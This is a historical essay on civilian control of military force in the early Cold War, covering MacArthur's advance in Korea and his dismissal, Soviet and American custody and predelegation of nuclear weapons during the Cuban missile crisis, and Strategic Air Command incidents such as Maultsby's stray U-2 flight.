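Beijing could not see the Joint Chiefs' query of 24 October or the policy MacArthur had broken. Truman supported MacArthur in public, announcing a "very complete unanimity of view" with him after their meeting at Wake Island, four days before the Chinese crossed the Yalu. An American spokesman had already told reporters in late September that MacArthur's instructions covered the whole "area" of Korea, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.N. Forces May Go Beyond the 38th Parallel* (1950).

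Defense Secretary George Marshall wanted the crossing of the 38th parallel to look like a general's military decision so that the UN would not have to vote on it. Chinese leaders would have been right to think that President Truman supported the crossing.

Truman and MacArthur had disagreed openly once, about Taiwan. In August MacArthur wrote a message to a veterans' organization about the island's military value to the United States. The Truman Library's *Foreign Policy Aspects of the MacArthur Statement* (1950) records State Department officials' fear that they would lose support at the UN because of it. In *Message from Louis Johnson to Douglas MacArthur* (1950), the defense secretary passed on Truman's order to withdraw the message, but newspapers and magazines already had the text. The US fleet also stayed in the Taiwan Strait, where Truman had sent it, so the practical difference between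 the two men was small for Beijing.

American aircraft had also repeatedly strayed into China. In late August the American delegate told the Security Council that a fighter might have strafed a Manchurian airstrip by mistake (*U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield*, Papers Past). On 22 September a B-29 bombed a railway yard at Antung, on the Chinese side of the Yalu. The crew knew before they landed that they had hit China, but Stratemeyer learned of it only from press reports two days later. He complained that a prompt report would have let the United States admit its mistake at the UN before the communist governments publicized it.

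These were probably accidents, but Beijing had to judge them together with the fleet and the approaching army. It was still protesting violations of its airspace on 18 October, the day before its troops crossed the Yalu.

### The attack on Sukhaya Rechka

Washington handled a similar mistake against the Soviet Union with more care. On 8 October two American jets attacked an airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, on the coast near Vladivostok, about 60 miles inside Soviet territory. *Case Studies of Actual and Alleged Overflights, 1930-1953* (George 1955), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that the jets made three strafing runs over the airfield, which had twenty fighters on it.

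The next day Andrei Gromyko, the deputy foreign minister, tried to hand a protest to the American chargé in Moscow, Walworth Barbour. The Soviet government demanded strict punishment for those responsible and assurances that such an attack would not happen again, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Russian Note of Protest* (1950). Barbour refused to take the note, saying that the aircraft were under UN command, so the Soviets should write to the UN or to MacArthur. American officials also denied the attack at first.

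Barbour himself was uncomfortable with leaving it there, and on 13 October he urged Washington to press on with an inquiry and publish the result (Barbour (1950), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*). Six days later the United States admitted the attack in a note to the UN secretary-general. The United States apologized, explained that the pilots had disobeyed specific instructions to stay clear of the frontier, and offered to pay whatever damages a UN commission might set. The air force had relieved the air group's commander and taken disciplinary steps against both pilots.

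Moscow never answered the offer. It did not retaliate or threaten to, and it broadcast its protest without the usual propaganda campaign. Soviet newspapers printed the protest on the same day as quotations from Lenin and Stalin about peaceful collaboration with capitalist countries.

The Soviets had already shown this restraint for eleven days before Washington admitted anything, so the apology cannot explain it. George thought they wanted to avoid open entanglement in Korea, and documents released since make this more plausible. On the day of the attack, Zhou was on his way to discuss the war, which Stalin wanted Chinese soldiers to fight for him.

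The American admission was still somewhat credible because Washington relieved a commander and offered money. These steps supported the claim that the attack was a mistake and gave Moscow a respectable reason to drop the matter. Washington took no comparable steps over MacArthur's order to advance to the border. It regretted the airfield attack from the start, whereas many officials still hoped that MacArthur's gamble would succeed.

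### MacArthur's dismissal

By March 1951 the UN forces had recovered from their retreat and were again near the 38th parallel. MacArthur could have used his old authority to cross it, but he had said in February that he would first wait for instructions. His last acts of insubordination were statements he made despite a presidential order, in force since 6 December 1950, to clear his public remarks on policy with Washington.

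On 20 March the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that Truman was about to offer talks on ending the war. Four days later MacArthur issued his own terms. He belittled China's military power, threatened it with collapse if the UN extended the war to its coast and interior bases, and offered to meet the enemy commander himself. Truman had to abandon his offer. The Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur only a reminder of the December order, reproduced in World War II Database's *US Joint Chiefs of Staff Message to MacArthur to Limit Statements* (1951).

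On 5 April, the House Republican leader read out a letter in which MacArthur endorsed using Chiang's troops against China. Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April and gave the command to Ridgway.

Dismissing MacArthur was a more credible signal than the discipline over Sukhaya Rechka because it did Truman far more political damage. MacArthur came home to enormous crowds, polls showed a large majority against the decision, and some Republicans called for impeachment. Truman would hardly have accepted that damage to hide a secret wish to attack China. In the Senate hearings that followed, Marshall and the Joint Chiefs publicly explained why they opposed a wider war, which gave Beijing further evidence.

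Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 for challenging his policy, but he had never repudiated the advance of the previous autumn. Chinese leaders could conclude from the dismissal that Truman did not intend to carry the war into Manchuria. They had no reason to think he had opposed the invasion of North Korea, which he had approved.

MacArthur's dismissal did not persuade the Chinese to stop fighting. They began a major offensive on 22 April 1951, eleven days after Truman announced it. They agreed to truce talks that summer, after the offensive had failed with heavy casualties and both sides had lost hope of a quick victory. In July the Joint Chiefs gave Ridgway a new directive to create conditions for a settlement.

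## Who could use nuclear weapons: delegated authority and warhead custody around 1962

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then, both governments had given some officers nuclear weapons that those officers could physically fire without help from the capital. Neither government knew much about what the other's officers were allowed to do.

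### The Cuban missile crisis in outline

In April 1961 about 1,200 Cuban exiles, organized by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Viktor Yesin's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba mainly to deter a second, larger invasion. Yesin, who served in Cuba as a young missile officer, adds that Khrushchev wanted Americans to feel the fear that U.S. missiles in Turkey and Italy caused in Moscow, and hoped for concessions over Berlin. Khrushchev planned to announce the deployment on a visit to Cuba in November, once the missiles were in place.

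An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Most of the advisers he consulted during the crisis, a group known as ExComm, at first favoured bombing the sites or invading. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He announced it on television on the evening of 22 October, and it took effect on the 24th. Meanwhile, the military prepared to bomb Cuba and then land more than 90,000 soldiers.

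Most American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war, and stayed there until 21 November. The United States had about 26,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, according to Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

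Khrushchev turned back most of the ships carrying weapons, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October he offered to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also asked Kennedy to remove the American missiles from Turkey. On 28 October he agreed to dismantle his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade and a secret one to withdraw the missiles from Turkey.

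### Why leaders give the power away

Nuclear weapons give governments a further reason to delegate authority, because an enemy might kill the leader or cut his communications before he can order retaliation. If nobody else could give the order, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by destroying a few buildings.

Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, report that by 1953 American officials increasingly doubted that the country's leaders would survive a surprise attack. The long-range missiles that appeared in 1957 cut the likely warning from hours to minutes. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes a command post 3,500 feet below the Pentagon that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested in November 1963, but the government never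 built it.

Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but measures that help with one goal often make the other harder. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. A government can tolerate a frontier commander who sometimes uses too much force, but it may not survive a similar error with a nuclear weapon.

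In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) distinguishes the authority to fire from the ability to fire, and points out that governments often have to hand over the ability much earlier than the authority. A submarine must leave port with a working torpedo, because its captain may be out of radio contact when he needs it.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower first approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. On 22 May 1957 he signed a broader authorization. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), early drafts of the authorization's guidelines covered attacks on American territory that left no time to consult him. Officials then worked on the detailed instructions until 1960. The National Security Archive (2001), a research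 centre in Washington, eventually persuaded the government to release them in part.

The instructions gave a few senior commanders, among them the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The permission covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad or at sea. According to a National Security Archive summary, an assault on such forces qualified only if the attackers evidently intended to make them "militarily ineffective", which ruled out border skirmishes. The permission applied only when there was no time or no means to reach the president, and it lapsed once someone could reach him or his successor.

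The instructions for forces abroad mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. This matched NATO's war plans, which already assumed early nuclear use. The rules for SAC are harder to reconstruct. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and SAC cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but censors have removed the part stating what SAC's commander could then do.

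Eisenhower was uneasy about delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the wording of several drafts of the instructions. In November 1959 he told the deputy defense secretary to meet the commanders in person and make sure they agreed on what the instructions meant. He let only six or seven commanders read the instructions and required them to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would hear of the delegation and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces.

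Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s. They made retaliation more likely, but secrecy limited how much they could deter Moscow, because advance permission can discourage an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists.

Kennedy inherited the instructions. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force, and later presidents modified them but kept some form of pre-delegation for years. A commander who followed these instructions in using a nuclear weapon would have been acting with authority, even if Kennedy opposed its use at the time.

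### The Jupiters and the electronic locks

The United States had also placed nuclear weapons on its allies' bases. Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey belonged to the host countries' air forces, while Americans kept custody of the warheads. Launching a missile required two keys, one held by an American officer. Chet Holifield, a congressman on the committee that oversaw atomic energy, told a closed session in February 1961 that this safeguard was worth little, because the Italians could hit the American "with a blackjack" and take his key. The missiles stood in open fields, and he thought three rifle bullets could disable one. Members of the committee had toured NATO bases a few months earlier and found a single American soldier guarding allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs.

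On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. These devices, now called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. If the code is kept elsewhere, a stolen key or a disloyal custodian is not enough to arm the weapon. The work had barely begun when the missile crisis started.

Kennedy therefore had to rely on orders. On 22 October, before his television address, he worried that an American attack on Cuba might bring a Soviet reprisal against the Jupiters, and that their crews would take it for the start of a general war and fire. He asked the Joint Chiefs to tell the crews not to fire. They objected that standing orders already prohibited this. Kennedy insisted on a new message, which forbade firing the Jupiters without his specific authorization and ordered the American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if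 anyone tried.

The instruction to wreck the missiles gave the custodians an option beyond refusing. But it worked only if an American was alive, loyal and within reach of the warhead, so Holifield's objection also applied to it.

### Soviet custodians

Soviet leaders relied on keeping warheads and launchers apart. The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate kept the warheads, and the troops who would fire them received them only on orders from above. In a 1992 letter to The New York Review of Books, the historian Mark Kramer wrote that even the Soviet Union's long-range missiles did not carry warheads in peacetime, and that the country had no tactical nuclear warheads in Eastern Europe in the early 1960s.

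But Soviet doctrine gave front commanders full discretion over tactical weapons once civilian leaders had released the warheads for a war. The leaders' reluctance to delegate was therefore mainly a reluctance to let warheads out of storage. Yesin reports an exception in 1959, when the Soviet Union secretly kept medium-range nuclear missiles and 12 launchers on duty in East Germany for six months.

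The system was under much more strain in Cuba. Major General Igor Statsenko commanded the medium-range missiles and Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of the warhead store, so custody was still separate. But both men served under General Issa Pliyev, the commander of all Soviet forces on the island. The warheads were also thousands of miles from Moscow, and an American invasion seemed to be coming.

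### What Pliyev was allowed to do

Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, Pliyev had 98 tactical nuclear weapons for defending Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 warheads for FKR cruise missiles (range about 111 miles), 12 for Luna short-range rockets, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. Everyone agrees that the medium-range missiles needed an order from Moscow, but there is dispute about whether the tactical weapons did.

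On 8 September 1962 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had an order ready that would have let Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he could not contact Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the operation, said that the commanders in Cuba had this authority anyway. He and other Soviet veterans later said that Malinovsky had given it to the commanders orally before they left for Cuba.

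Gribkov had some documentary support. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked for Kennedy, answered Kramer's letter by quoting a retrospective study by the Soviet General Staff. According to the study, the commander in Cuba was permitted, if he could get no instructions, "as an exception, personally to take the decision" to use tactical nuclear weapons. Schlesinger added that the planners expected the Americans to sink the ship that provided Pliyev's only link to Moscow. If so, Pliyev would probably have lost contact with Moscow early in any invasion, and the exception would have amounted to general permission to use the weapons.

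In 1992 Kramer doubted that the tactical warheads had been in Cuba at all, but documents have since proved him wrong. His argument about authority has held up better. Kramer's *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (1995) treats the unsigned order as evidence that Malinovsky considered delegating authority and decided against it. It also cites telegrams of 22 and 25 October that, in Kramer's account, categorically forbade any nuclear use without Moscow's approval.

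Notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting on 22 and 23 October, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), contain some evidence for each side. The Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met at ten in the evening, Moscow time, a few hours before Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev feared an invasion: "they can attack, and we will respond." He proposed telling Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons at first, but to use the tactical ones if American troops landed from the air. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, because otherwise the Americans would have grounds for using nuclear weapons. The telegram sent to Pliyev ordered him to prepare to repel an invasion without Statsenko's missiles or any of Beloborodov's warheads.

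Kramer had argued in 1992 that Khrushchev was too afraid of nuclear war to let a general start one in Cuba. The notes weaken that argument, since Khrushchev was at least willing to discuss allowing it. They also fit badly with the idea that Pliyev already had clear permission that the leaders knew about, because Khrushchev spoke as if the matter were still open, and the minister who had supposedly granted the permission was urging caution.

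On 26 October Pliyev reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the tactical weapons for launch if the Americans landed. Moscow refused both. The next afternoon Malinovsky wrote that he could "categorically confirm" that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. His message is published under the two men's code names as *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962).

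The National Security Archive takes this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, because Moscow would hardly have needed to send it unless the commanders thought they could fire. That is possible, but Kennedy had just sent the Jupiter crews a similar reminder even though they already had orders. The word "confirm" suggests that a ban was in force before the 27th, and Pliyev would not have asked for authority on the 26th if he believed he already had it.

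Norris's and Kramer's accounts both imply that Pliyev had no advance permission in the last week of October, but they differ on the summer and early autumn. Norris accepts that Pliyev had been given permission and says that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech, while Kramer says that Pliyev had none at any time during the crisis. Malinovsky probably told his commanders something like what the draft order said, since many of them remembered it and the General Staff recorded it. The draft is unsigned, which suggests that Khrushchev had not approved the permission. If so, Malinovsky promised it privately, and as a minister he had no authority to delegate the use of the weapons.

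### A ban without a lock

The telegram of 27 October made no exception for a loss of contact, so Pliyev would have been disobeying an explicit order if he had then fired a Luna at an American beachhead. But no device would have stopped him. Kramer found no technical safeguards on any of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. The National Security Archive believes that the medium-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but agrees that commanders could physically launch the tactical ones. The Council on Foreign Relations goes too far in writing that commanders did not need "permission or launch codes" for these, since they did need permission and had been refused it.

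Pliyev could not have fired the warheads alone. He would have needed Beloborodov's custodians to release them, drivers to move them and launch crews to fit and fire them, and any of these men could have refused. This obstacle was shrinking as Soviet troops unloaded more tactical warheads from the freighter *Aleksandrovsk* on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. They were unloading them because Moscow still planned to leave those weapons in Cuba, a plan it dropped in November.

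The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet troops would almost certainly have used tactical nuclear weapons at the start of an invasion. This seems too confident, given the ban and the number of men who would have had to ignore it, but the danger was still serious. The American plan called for days of bombing before the landings. The custodians and the crews would have been under attack together, probably out of touch with Moscow, with orders to defend the island and few ways to do so without nuclear weapons. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without authorization on the day of the telegram, before any bombing had begun.

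### What each side knew about the other

American intelligence never found a nuclear warhead in Cuba, but planners assumed that the medium-range missiles had them. They saw a Luna launcher in photographs on 25 October and knew it could fire nuclear or conventional rockets, but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear ones. They mistook the FKR cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon. Some of those missiles were intended to strike the American naval base at Guantánamo.

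Officials who recommended an invasion therefore did not consider whether Pliyev had permission to use such weapons. McNamara learned of them only at the Havana conference, thirty years later. He said afterwards that the United States would certainly have answered a nuclear attack on its troops with nuclear weapons. The secrecy also kept the weapons from serving their purpose, which was to deter an invasion.

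Soviet leaders had no public information about Eisenhower's instructions. Glaeser argues that Khrushchev and Kennedy each assumed that the other controlled his own forces. Each worried more about his own officers, Kennedy about the Jupiter crews and Khrushchev about Pliyev. Neither seems to have considered that the other might have the same problem.

In his speech on 22 October, Kennedy said he would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. A launch by a rogue officer would have counted the same as one ordered by Khrushchev. The threat gave Khrushchev a strong reason to keep control of his missiles and removed any temptation to fire one and disavow it. It also committed Kennedy to full retaliation even if Khrushchev had done everything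 he could to prevent the launch.

### Custody since the crisis

Kramer thinks the crisis strengthened a Soviet preference for central control. Moscow began using technical locks as well as procedural rules, and in the mid-1960s it signed secret agreements to store warheads in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, as it already had with East Germany. Its allies owned aircraft and missiles that could deliver the warheads, but only Soviet troops could enter the storage bunkers.

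Romania drew a different conclusion from the Cuban crisis. In a note printed with Kramer's article, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff recounts that in October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister privately told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Romania would stay neutral in a war that began as the crisis had. Rusk answered that it would matter whether there were nuclear weapons on Romanian soil. The Romanians said there were none and offered to let the Americans check. A country that hosts another's warheads may become a target whether or not it has any say in their use.

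The United States still keeps nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, about 100 in total according to public estimates in 2025. In July 2025, analysts saw signs that some had also returned to Lakenheath in England, but neither the American nor the British government confirmed this. American personnel hold the bombs in underground vaults. The bombs have coded locks, and allied pilots could drop them only after the American president authorized it.

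In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and compared the plan to the American practice of stationing such weapons in allied countries. Belarus has aircraft and Iskander missiles that can carry them. When the two countries' defence ministers signed the agreement that May, Russia's Sergei Shoigu said that Moscow would keep control of the weapons and of any decision to use them. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, has said that dozens of warheads have arrived, and has sometimes talked as though he would help decide on their use. Satellite images show a guarded depot near Asipovichy that looks built for warheads, but by 2025 it was still unclear from the images whether any were inside. In December 2025 Lukashenko announced that Russia's Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, had gone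 on duty in Belarus.

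## Strategic Air Command in October 1962 and the stray U-2 over Chukotka

Without President Kennedy's knowledge, the US Air Force did several things during the missile crisis that could have alarmed Moscow. Most involved the bombers, missiles and spy planes of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The most dangerous came on 27 October 1962, when Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 about 300 miles into the Soviet Union by mistake.

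Hardly any of this was insubordinate. In several cases someone had approved an activity before the crisis and nobody thought to cancel it.

| Act | Who decided | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Move to DEFCON 2, 24 October | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on the air force's proposal | Authorized |
| Uncoded message to SAC's bases, 24 October | General Power | His own choice of how to carry out an authorized alert |
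| Atlas test launch, 26 October | Planners, before the crisis | Authorized earlier, not recalled |
| Improvised launch system at Malmstrom, by 27 October | General Power and a wing commander | Authorized within SAC, but it made an unauthorized launch easier |
| Air-sampling flight to the North Pole, 27 October | SAC, as routine | Authorized earlier, not recalled |
| Crossing into Soviet airspace | Nobody | Accident |
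| Nuclear missiles on the fighters sent to meet the U-2 | Alert planners, in advance | Standing orders |

### General Power's message

In a popular account of the crisis, SAC went to DEFCON 2 without seeking approval from anyone. Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis 50th Anniversary Consensus Announcement and DEFCON 2* repeats this account and adds that Kennedy was outraged.

The Joint Chiefs' papers, published in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contradict this. On 22 October General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, proposed that SAC reach a "maximum readiness posture" by noon the next day. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, postponed this until the blockade took effect. On the 23rd the Joint Chiefs cabled SAC to start at 1400 hours the following day. *Gambling with Armageddon* (Sherwin, 2020) puts the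 change at 10 a.m. in Washington, which matches the cable if it used Greenwich time.

SAC's official history of the crisis, which Burr summarizes in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use by 24 October. At any moment, 65 armed bombers were in the air.

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, had orders to raise the alert, but nobody had told him how to announce it. Soon after DEFCON 2 began, he addressed all his wings in an uncoded radio message that Soviet listeners could also understand. He said that SAC was in "an advanced state of readiness" and asked his officers to use calm judgement and to telephone if an instruction confused them.

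Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis as an American official, thought Power had decided on his own to "rub it in", without the knowledge of Kennedy, the defense secretary, Taylor or ExComm. Garthoff got the story from an SAC intelligence officer who was present. Power's words sound more like a safety briefing than a taunt, though he could have sent a safety briefing in code.

Power disobeyed nobody, but he sent the Soviet Union a signal that Kennedy did not know about. In his defence, Soviet intelligence might have detected so large an alert anyway, and announcing it made it look less like preparation for a surprise attack than trying to hide it would have. But Kennedy was trying to choose his signals carefully. He and his advisers were supervising the blockade closely so that no captain would board a Soviet ship before Soviet leaders had had time to think. Those leaders could not tell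 that Power's broadcast was separate from this plan. According to Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the Soviet leaders raised their own nuclear alert level, though not as high as the American one. It is unclear whether the broadcast influenced that decision.

### A missile test and an improvised launch system

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many of the crisis's accidents and oversights in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), including one at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When American forces went to DEFCON 3, an Atlas intercontinental missile there was ready for a test flight later that week. Crews began fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it but left the test missile as it was, and launched it at four in the morning on 26 October. In the passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Sagan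 writes that the political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know of it.

In the Arms Control Wonk article, Michael Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to connect the test launch with Cuba or wanted to send the Kremlin a message. There is no evidence that he meant to send a message, and an oversight is enough to explain the launch. The test already had approval, so it would go ahead unless someone stopped it. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962 and probably could not see the launch, though a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads on the neighbouring missiles might have mistaken it for the first shot of a war.

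The other episode concerns the first Minuteman missiles, which the air force was installing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Sagan found evidence that officers there had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so they could launch them immediately and independently. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reported that this circumvented the normal safety rules and let the officers fire without authorization from Washington.

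Malmstrom Air Force Base's own history, *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, gives a less sinister reason. The wing had accepted its first Minutemen before Boeing's technicians finished testing them, and nobody was sure they would work. Power ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway. His airmen had to "kluge the system", and the first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. Civilian contractors stayed at the sites to keep the missiles working. Joe Andrew, who served on an early Minuteman crew, recalled in The World's *America's missileers stand ready to launch nuclear weapons* (2016) that all they knew about operating the missile was "the panic".

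The base's explanation is more convincing than the idea of a plan to escape Kennedy's control. Power had been told to get as many weapons ready as he could, and these missiles were new. But the danger Sagan identified existed whatever Power's motive. The Minuteman was designed so that crews in separate control centres had to agree before a missile could be launched. A system rigged up in a few days was unlikely to keep all of those checks, so for a time there was less to physically stop Andrus's men from starting a war without authority.

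### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a veteran of an air force missile squadron on Okinawa, says that a coded radio message in the early hours of 28 October 1962 ordered crews on the island to launch their nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015) put the number at 32 missiles, which could reach Beijing and Vladivostok. He says the men who received the order doubted it and asked for confirmation, and a flustered major then radioed an order to stand down. A report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, carried in the Asia-Pacific Journal's *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, cited testimony from more than one veteran.

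Other missile veterans mostly do not believe this account. In emails published as *Okinawa near nuclear launch* (Perkins and Tritten, 2015), a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes said about six people had already told him the story was false. The head of a missile veterans' association replied that he had asked the members most likely to know, and none of them thought it had happened.

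The most detailed rebuttal is Mindling's *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), first written in 2016. Mindling serviced Mace missiles in Germany and later co-wrote a history of them. He left Bordne's story out of the book because he could not corroborate it. Bordne said that the Okinawa crews were at DEFCON 2, but Mindling found no record of any air force unit in the Pacific at that level. A former launch officer from Okinawa also contradicted Bordne, telling Mindling that crews there had no launch keys, received no mid-shift codes and did not know their targets.

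Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The launch officer arrived only in 1965, by which time procedures may have changed. The head of the veterans' association remembered having two keys and two pouches on a related missile system. Mindling himself points out that Mace missiles stood on quick-reaction alert whatever the DEFCON level, so Bordne could be right about the order even if he is wrong about the level. Mindling also allows that something unusual may have happened on that shift and become exaggerated in Bordne's memory.

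Still, nobody has produced a document that supports the story, and many people should have witnessed an order to fire 32 missiles. The evidence is too weak to count this as a known near-launch.

### Maultsby's flight

Maultsby took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska at midnight on 27 October, four in the morning in Washington. He was to fly to the North Pole and back in just under eight hours to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere throughout October, and the sampling flights continued.

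The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) reconstructed the flight from official charts, interviews and Maultsby's unpublished journals. He found that nobody at SAC headquarters had considered suspending these missions. Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know he had gone.

A rescue aircraft accompanied Maultsby as far as Barter Island, off Alaska's northern coast. After that he had to steer by the stars, because a compass is useless near the pole. He carried cards showing where particular stars should appear at each stage, and he checked their positions with a sextant. But the northern lights dazzled him until he could hardly tell one star from another. He distrusted his last few readings but held his course. When he thought he had reached the pole, he turned round to return to Alaska but flew towards the Soviet Union instead.

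The pilot crossed the coast of Chukotka, the Soviet peninsula opposite Alaska, at 11:59 a.m. Washington time, when he should have been landing. He was more than a thousand miles off course. A chart described by the National Security Archive (2008) shows Soviet MiG fighters taking off from Pevek, on the northern coast, three minutes earlier. Others came from Anadyr in the south about half an hour later. The fighters were trying to shoot him down, but they could climb to only about 60,000 feet, and he was at 70,000.

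Maultsby could still talk to the rescue aircraft by radio. Its crew asked what stars he could see, and he said Orion was slightly to the left of his nose, which suggested he was flying south. Lieutenant Fred Okimoto, the navigator who had planned his route, noticed the sun starting to rise at Eielson and asked whether Maultsby could see it. He couldn't, so he had to be hundreds of miles west of Alaska. The navigators told him to turn left.

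Meanwhile, an unfamiliar voice using Maultsby's call sign kept telling him to turn right, which would have taken him further into the Soviet Union. When he challenged the speaker with a code, he got no answer. Then he picked up balalaika music from a radio station ahead of him and realized where he was. He turned until the station was behind him and Orion was off his right wingtip.

SAC headquarters in Nebraska had a much better idea of the U-2 pilot's position than he did. American listening posts were intercepting Soviet air-defence radar reports, and officers plotted his track and the MiGs' on a screen. They did not tell him what they knew, because a precise warning might have revealed to the Soviets that the United States could read these reports.

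At 1:28 p.m., with 12 minutes of fuel left, Maultsby switched off his engine and began to glide. He landed on an ice strip at Kotzebue, in western Alaska, at 2:25 p.m. He had been in the air for 10 hours and 25 minutes, a record for a U-2.

### The nuclear-armed escorts

As the MiGs followed Maultsby towards Alaska, SAC asked for two F-102 fighters to protect him. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear-tipped Falcons, the standard procedure at a higher level of alert. One such Falcon could destroy a whole formation of Soviet bombers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the pilots would have had nothing else to use against the MiGs.

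The pilots officially needed the president's authority to fire a nuclear weapon, but each man was alone in his cockpit and could launch a missile by pushing a few buttons. One of them, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was 26 and not long out of flight school. He wondered what he would do if he met a MiG, since using the weapon and failing to answer an attack were both almost unthinkable.

The rules might not have helped him much. Eisenhower had approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, and a pilot would have had seconds to decide whether that covered MiGs chasing a lost American plane near the coast. In the end, the American fighters met only Maultsby.

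The officers who wrote the alert procedures had a Soviet bomber raid in mind, while those who scheduled the sampling flights expected an ordinary October. Each arrangement made some sense alone, but nobody had planned for the combination, which sent inexperienced pilots with nuclear missiles towards Soviet fighters whose pilots had good reason to be in the air.

### What Washington knew

At 1:41 p.m., the air force told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the plane was missing. It had crossed the Soviet coast an hour and 42 minutes earlier. McNamara left his meeting with the Joint Chiefs and telephoned Kennedy at 1:45. By then Maultsby was out of Soviet airspace. The first report to the White House attributed the stray flight to a faulty gyroscope and left it unclear whether he had entered Soviet territory or only come close.

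General David Burchinal remembered in 1975 that McNamara had run out shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. His account can't be quite right, because the two governments set up the hotline only after the crisis.

Because of the delay, Kennedy could not influence the most dangerous part of the flight. If a MiG had caught Maultsby, or Schmutz had fired, the president could have learned of a battle over the Bering Strait before he knew that an American plane was near it.

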